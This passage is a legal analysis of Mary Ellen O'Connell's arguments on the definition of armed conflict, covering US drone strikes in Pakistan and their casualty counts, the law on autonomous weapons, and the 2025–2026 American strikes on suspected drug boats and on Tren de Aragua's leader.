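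Later counts listed militants and civilians separately. Barnidge cites another study by Bergen and Tiedemann and the running tally of the *Long War Journal*, a website that tracks the strikes. Orr gives a later figure from New America.

| Count | Period | Reported dead | How the count divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilcullen and Exum | 2006 to early 2009 | 700 | 14 intended targets |
| Bergen and Tiedemann, first count | 2006 to October 2009 | 750–1,000 | about 20 leaders |
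| Bergen and Tiedemann, second count | 2004 to February 2010 | 830–1,210 | 550–850 militants; just over 30% civilians |
| New America, cited by Orr | 2004 to 2010 | 1,359–2,171 | 1,082–1,736 militants; about 21% non-militants |
| *Long War Journal* | 2006 to March 2012 | 2,333 | 2,195 militants and 138 civilians, or about 6% |

These figures don't show how many of the dead were lawful targets. "Militant" is not a legal category, and O'Connell objected that the American government had little concrete information about anyone except the leaders it was targeting. The American and Pakistani governments had also kept journalists out of the border region. But the later counts suggest that most of the dead belonged to armed groups, so the 50 to 1 ratio does not compare civilians to fighters.

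### Harold Koh's answer

The American government first publicly defended the legality of the Pakistan strikes on 25 March 2010, when Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, spoke to the American Society of International Law. He said the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces", and could use force under its right of self-defence. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that Koh had treated armed conflict and self-defence as separate justifications, and had defended killing without warning under each. On that reading, American officials could rely on self-defence even if O'Connell was right that there had been no armed conflict in Pakistan.

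O'Connell replied that Koh had dropped the term "global war on terror" but kept the policy. She noted that al-Qaeda was active in Britain, Spain, Indonesia and elsewhere, but that none of these countries considered itself at war with the group. Britain had also declared that, in its understanding, the term "armed conflict" in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions did not cover acts of terrorism, "whether concerted or in isolation". This is good evidence that a terrorist attack does not by itself create an armed conflict, but it is less helpful on Pakistan, where the United States was attacking groups that also fought its troops across the border.

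The American position had some support from *Hamdan v Rumsfeld* (2006), in which the US Supreme Court considered the rights of a Guantánamo detainee. The Bush administration had argued that Common Article 3, on conflicts "not of an international character", did not cover the conflict with al-Qaeda because it spanned several countries. The majority held that the article covers any armed conflict that is not between states. Justices Clarence Thomas and Antonin Scalia dissented. Barnidge finds both readings reasonable, but thinks the majority gave too much weight to the article's official commentary, which describes conflicts within a single country.

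The majority in *Hamdan* treated the fighting with al-Qaeda as an armed conflict. But the detainee was captured in Afghanistan, where nobody doubted that there was an armed conflict. The judges decided which protections he had, not whether the United States could kill people in Pakistan, and they did not examine whether there were organized groups or intense fighting there. O'Connell did not discuss the case in her chapter, her written testimony or her November note.

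### Fighters who cross the border

Orr applied the same two criteria as O'Connell and concluded that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda. On intensity, he pointed out that the judges in *Boškoski* had found an armed conflict in Macedonia although the highest estimate of deaths was 168, far fewer than the Americans al-Qaeda had killed. On organization, he cited al-Qaeda's bylaws, committees and regional commanders, and a series of attacks beginning in Yemen in 1992 and extending to the 2008 attack on the Danish embassy in Pakistan.

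Orr's evidence is good for al-Qaeda's leadership, but for convenience he treats al-Qaeda and the Afghan and Pakistani Taliban as a single group. Each group must meet the organization criterion separately. O'Connell had already noted that many groups in Pakistan called themselves Taliban, but only some were organized and only some sympathized with al-Qaeda. Orr also adds together attacks on several continents over 16 years, whereas the deaths in Macedonia all came from fighting in one small country.

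The violence along the border is better evidence of intensity. Militants attacked American troops in Afghanistan and fled into Pakistan, where the United States had carried out almost 300 drone strikes by 2012. Together, these attacks and strikes look more like sustained fighting than a series of crimes, though O'Connell's committee had not settled when violence in two countries can be counted together.

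Glazier told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that enemy fighters are lawful targets essentially anywhere. He added that an attack in a neutral country requires either that country's consent or its failure to stop the fighters from using its territory, and that the threat must be imminent. O'Connell answered that Mexico complains about criminals and weapons crossing from the United States, but Americans would not let the Mexican military fire missiles at hotels in Arizona where it thought the criminals were hiding. Her comparison is a strong argument about sovereignty, but it does not show that a fighter regains civilian protection by crossing a border. Arizona also has a working police force, whereas Pakistan had little control over its tribal areas.

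Barnidge likewise argues that the armed conflict follows the fighter if the person's acts are sufficiently connected with it. He cites the American pilots who shot down Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. But Yamamoto was flying to inspect Japanese troops in a war between states, not sheltering in a neutral country. Barnidge also relies on *Kunarac* (2002), in which war crimes judges held that the laws of war can apply away from the fighting. They were deciding whether distant crimes were connected closely enough with a conflict to count as war crimes, which does not settle who may be killed without warning.

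Barnidge's alternative argument is that Pakistan was fighting its own armed conflict and that the United States' intervention overlapped with it. This argument fits O'Connell's definition better. She could accept it for the period from spring 2009, but she would still require an invitation from Pakistan.

### Self-defence without an armed conflict

Two days before Koh's speech, Anderson (2010), in *Rise of the Drones*, had urged the administration to rely on self-defence as a category "broader and separate from armed conflict". If he was right, the strikes could be lawful even if O'Connell's definition of armed conflict was correct.

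She replied by citing two judgments of the International Court of Justice. In *Nicaragua v United States* (1986), the judges held that only a serious use of force counts as an armed attack, and that minor border incidents and small shipments of weapons to rebels do not. In *Congo v Uganda*, armed groups based in Congo had raided Uganda for years. Congo did not control them, and the judges held that its failure to stop them did not entitle Uganda to attack them in Congo. O'Connell concluded that the United States could not use force in a country that was not responsible for an armed attack. She thought American self-defence in Afghanistan had ended in 2002, when an Afghan assembly chose Hamid Karzai as leader. After that, American forces were there by invitation, which did not extend to Pakistan.

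Orr answers that Article 51 of the UN Charter does not say that a state must carry out the armed attack. The drafters rejected a version that specified attacks "by any State", and three of the court's judges have since questioned or rejected the requirement. Orr also argues that a state which fails to stop armed groups on its territory cannot object when the victims of those groups use force against the groups. He cites the wide acceptance of the American invasion of Afghanistan, but O'Connell can explain that acceptance by the Taliban government's responsibility for al-Qaeda.

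*Congo v Uganda* is a weaker precedent for O'Connell than it first appears, because the judges declined to decide whether a state may defend itself against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces". She acknowledged this, noting that the raids on Uganda had killed dozens of people, not hundreds or thousands. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000. Her better reply is that force used long after an attack is an unlawful reprisal rather than self-defence. She also denied that a state may kill people to pre-empt attacks they might carry out. Orr regards al-Qaeda's attacks since 1992 as a continuing campaign, so on his view the need for defence had not ended.

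If Orr is right about self-defence, the first American strikes could fall within O'Connell's exception for a state beginning to defend itself, even without an existing armed conflict. The United States would still have to show that force was necessary for its defence and proportionate to the attack. O'Connell doubted that it could, citing Kilcullen's testimony to Congress that the strikes were uniting Pakistanis around the extremists. But Kilcullen also testified that the strikes damaged al-Qaeda's leadership.

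## Autonomous weapons and the boat strikes (2014–2026)

In a 2014 chapter, *Banning Autonomous Killing*, O'Connell wrote that missiles and bombs are lawful only within the actual fighting of an armed conflict, however a state deploys them. The rule therefore covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human decision. It would bar the CIA from sending such a weapon to find and kill a man on a quiet road in Yemen, just as it bars the CIA from firing a missile at him itself.

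This rule limits where a state may use battlefield weapons. O'Connell's definition of armed conflict therefore cannot justify banning autonomous weapons inside a war, though she does not say so. When two armies are fighting intensely, an armed conflict exists whether soldiers or software choose the targets. To justify a ban there too, she needs a separate argument about human decisions.

### A human decision close to the killing

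O'Connell argues that a human being must make the final decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". Two scholars of military law, Schmitt and Thurnher, had argued that humans would always be part of the decision because humans build and program autonomous weapons. O'Connell replied that the delay matters, because someone who programmed a weapon months or years before an attack has no meaningful part in the killing.

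Part of O'Connell's reasoning is that a soldier must still make a moral judgment about whether to kill, even when the law permits it. She also worries about accountability, because criminal law punishes a killing only if the killer had a guilty state of mind, and a computer has none. She accepts that computers might one day apply the rules of war as well as experienced military lawyers do, so better software would not resolve her objection.

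O'Connell proposed a treaty requiring a human being to make any decision to use offensive lethal force shortly before the force takes effect. She left the permitted delay to negotiators, but suggested requiring more time for a decision about a single enemy fighter than for one about a squadron of attack drones. Defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, could be more automatic if they operated on the state's own territory or the high seas. She thought the treaty might also require states to refit intercontinental ballistic missiles so that someone could abort an attack after launch.

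Richard Jackson, a Pentagon lawyer, said that states cannot write a treaty about a technology not yet in use. O'Connell answered that they had already done so when they banned blinding laser weapons.

### Whether existing law is enough

In 2014 O'Connell called her central rule new and admitted that its support in existing law rested on inference and analogy. In a 2023 essay, *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she went much further, arguing that existing law already forbids these weapons and that a treaty would help mainly by making the law better known.

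She argues that even the programmers cannot predict what a learning system will do. A weapon programmed to attack members of Islamic State might learn to attack Iranian protesters, whom the Iranian government also calls terrorists. It might even use force where there is no armed conflict, and so start one. This argument is strong against a weapon that changes its own targets in the field, but autonomous weapons need not learn at all, and it is weaker against one whose software the military has fixed and tested beforehand.

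O'Connell also relied on commanders' duty to oversee operations. The customary rule she cites makes commanders criminally liable if they fail to act when they know, or have reason to know, that their subordinates are committing war crimes. That rule requires supervision, but it does not require a person to choose each target. She preferred stricter conditions proposed by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. The person in charge would have to understand the situation around each attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, have time to deliberate, and be able to call the attack off. She acknowledged that these conditions amount to a ban.

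The rest of her case comes from natural law, the theory that some legal rules follow from moral truths and bind states regardless of what they agree to. O'Connell thinks the ban on force and the basic limits on killing in war are rules of this kind, so neither treaties nor custom can weaken them. In 2010, her committee instead inferred its definition of armed conflict from what states did and said. A government that rejects natural law therefore has less reason to accept her conclusion about autonomous weapons than her definition of armed conflict.

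Her opponents think that existing law can govern these weapons. The rules already forbid a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a machine might follow them better than a frightened soldier. Ronald Arkin, who studied the question with US Army funding, believes that software could account for proportionality and recognize an attempt to surrender. Anderson and his co-author Waxman expect robots to make more accurate decisions than people. The American government has argued that states should encourage such weapons because they could reduce civilian casualties. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not manual control of the weapon.

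O'Connell replied that a weapon's accuracy is irrelevant if the state had no right to use force. That is true of any weapon, not only autonomous ones. In a lawful war, her case against an accurate autonomous weapon depends on conscience and accountability. Courts could deal with part of the accountability problem by punishing commanders who recklessly deploy a weapon they don't understand. Her argument from conscience is a moral one that no test of a machine's performance could refute, but if the machine were more accurate, more civilians would die under a ban.

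States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to O'Connell, China, Russia and the United States were blocking a ban there in 2023. Later that year the parties asked a group of government experts to reach consensus on elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026.

### The strikes on suspected drug boats

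Requiring a human to make the decision to strike would not have prevented the American strikes on suspected drug boats, because people ordered them. O'Connell's objection to these strikes depends on her definition of armed conflict.

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a speedboat in the southern Caribbean, and President Donald Trump said that 11 people had died. His administration linked them to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. According to Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear*, a second strike killed two people who had survived the first. After another strike on 5 December 2026, CBS News's *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) reported at least 248 deaths in the campaign. Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) cites a count by the news outlet The Hill of at least 74 strikes and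 250 deaths.

The administration told Congress that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with drug cartels it did not name. It called the cartels "non-state armed groups" and the suspected smugglers "unlawful combatants". It also claimed a right of self-defence on the ground that drug trafficking was an armed attack. A Justice Department memorandum sets out the legal argument, but it is dated three days after the first strike and was still secret when WOLA, a human rights organization in Washington, published its study of the campaign.

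O'Connell answered that "no hostilities were occurring in the Caribbean", according to the University of Notre Dame's page *Mary Ellen O'Connell*, which collects her press comments. She considered it irrelevant that the boat was reportedly on the high seas. Its location affects whether the strike violated another state's sovereignty, but the people on board have a right to life wherever they are.

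Without an armed conflict, the law-enforcement standard applies. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, made the first strike very hard to defend under that standard when he said that, on Trump's orders, the military had blown up the boat instead of intercepting it, as the Catholic magazine America reported. Police methods were hard to apply in Yemen or Pakistan's tribal areas, but in the Caribbean the US Coast Guard had successfully boarded such boats for years without using lethal force. Just Security notes that the law of the sea allows warships to board vessels without a nationality. The American naval handbook has rules for warning shots and disabling fire in drug operations, but permits lethal force only in self-defence.

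### Applying the two criteria

Tren de Aragua shows some signs of organization. Michigan Public (2026) describes how its leaders took control of a Venezuelan prison, ruled the inmates through force and extortion, and added a zoo and a casino. The gang had leaders who could enforce their orders, and for a time it controlled a base. But the war crimes judges in *Haradinaj* required a group organized well enough to confront its enemy "with military means". Running a prison does not show military training or a common military strategy, and the gang's size is unclear. O'Connell accepts that some armed groups sell drugs to pay for a war against a government, but she told the BBC that there was "no evidence" that this gang was one of them.

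Just Security accepts that the ELN, a Colombian guerrilla movement, and Mexico's Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels arguably meet the organization criterion because they have fought their own governments. Critics of the boat strikes can make their case without the doubtful reasoning that O'Connell's committee used to exclude Mexico's gangs in 2010. Even if a cartel is an organized armed group, an armed conflict also requires intense fighting between it and the United States, and only the United States has used military force.

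O'Connell's committee required an exchange of fighting for an armed conflict, as its view of the *Cheonan* sinking showed, and the boat strikes have come from only one side. The campaign might look intense enough by numbers alone, because it has lasted 15 months and killed more people than the fighting in Macedonia that the judges in *Boškoski* classed as an armed conflict, but in Macedonia both sides were shooting. If one side's strikes were enough, a government could create an armed conflict by killing enough people. Even under that rule, the first strike, on 2 September, would be unlawful because there were no earlier strikes to count.

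### The best defence of the strikes

The administration's better argument is self-defence. If drug trafficking is an armed attack, the first missile could fall within O'Connell's own exception for a state beginning to defend itself. Drugs kill many Americans, and ordinary policing may not deter the cartels. Rubio said the cartels expect to lose 2 percent of their cargo and budget for it. On this argument, a government facing a well-armed criminal organization should not have to wait for an attack on American troops. The Pentagon says its operations comply with the law of armed conflict, according to Inquisitr.

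The argument's weak point is its claim that trafficking is an armed attack. Under *Nicaragua*, even small shipments of weapons to rebels are not armed attacks, and selling drugs to willing buyers is further still from a use of force. Chatham House's *Attacks on 'drug boats' are pushing the US away from the consensus* (2025) calls the arguments from self-defence, terrorism and armed conflict "rather far-fetched". The claim is particularly weak for Tren de Aragua, which has no large-scale role in smuggling cocaine across borders, according to InSight Crime researchers cited by Michigan Public. Rubio's figure is not evidence that anyone on the boats was about to kill someone, though it may show that seizures don't deter the cartels.

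Even in a real armed conflict with a cartel, the crews would probably not be lawful targets. Just Security compares them to civilians who drive ammunition from a factory to a port. Experts consulted by the Red Cross agreed that such drivers are not taking a direct part in the fighting, although their trucks are lawful targets. During the war against Islamic State, the Pentagon concluded that the drivers who took the group's oil to market were civilians. Fighters from a cartel's armed wing could be lawful targets in such a conflict, but O'Connell doubts that the American government knows enough about who is on the boats.

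In an armed conflict, killing the two survivors of the first strike would have been a war crime, because the law of war protects shipwrecked people. Just Security and WOLA argue that it was not a war crime because there was no war. But under peacetime law, killing the other nine people was also unlawful, and all 11 deaths may be murder.

### Cartels and al-Qaeda

A lawyer who applies the organization and intensity criteria can accept that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda but reject the claim that it is in one with the cartels. Al-Qaeda had attacked the United States and fought American forces in Afghanistan, so the main disputes were about how far that conflict extended and whether attacks in different countries counted together. There is no fighting with the cartels anywhere that could extend to the boats. Just Security also points out that the Pentagon's own manual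 on the law of war uses the same criteria, so the administration is departing from a test that American military lawyers had accepted.

O'Connell treats the two campaigns as the same error. She told the magazine *America* that targeted killing "was never lawful", even against terrorism suspects, and that presidents had used it since the Clinton administration. In the subtitle of her essay *Killing For Show* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), she describes the boat killings as a harmful consequence of "accommodating law to power". Taken literally, "never" goes further than her own definition, which would allow American soldiers to kill al-Qaeda fighters without warning during the fighting in Afghanistan. She was more precise when she told reporters that intentional killing "outside armed conflict hostilities" is unlawful unless it immediately saves a life.

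O'Connell considers the first boat strike a clearer violation than the strikes in Yemen. In an article that Editorji republished in reworded form, she argued that the Yemen strikes were not connected closely enough with the war in Afghanistan, whereas the first boat strike had no connection with any hostilities. Lawyers who think the conflict with al-Qaeda extended to its members in other countries would accept her view of the boat strike but not of Yemen.

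Her view that the earlier campaign prepared the way for the later one has some support. RUSI, a British defence research institute, says the boat strikes borrow tactics from the war on terror for use against an enemy the administration has not defined. In both campaigns, officials also relied on undisclosed evidence to decide who belonged to the enemy. But the borrowing does not prove that the original claim against al-Qaeda was wrong.

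### The killing of Tren de Aragua's leader

On 12 June 2026 an American strike killed Héctor Guerrero Flores, the leader of Tren de Aragua, in Venezuela. He was in a small shack deep in the countryside, according to McCoy (2026), *In killing gang leader, Trump brings war-on-terror tactics to Latin America*. The Atlantic Council's *The recent US-Venezuelan strike on Tren de Aragua's leader will reverberate* calls the attack a drone strike. American forces had seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January, but by June the two governments were cooperating. The American commander thanked Venezuelan security forces for their support in a "successful joint operation", according to Just Security's *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela*.

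Venezuela's cooperation may mean that the strike did not violate its sovereignty, but by O'Connell's reasoning about Pakistan's consent, Venezuela could lawfully have allowed a missile strike only if it was in an armed conflict with the gang. O'Connell said that Guerrero was "a prime example of someone who should have been arrested and tried". Since Venezuelan forces took part in the operation, the two governments would have to explain why they could not arrest him.
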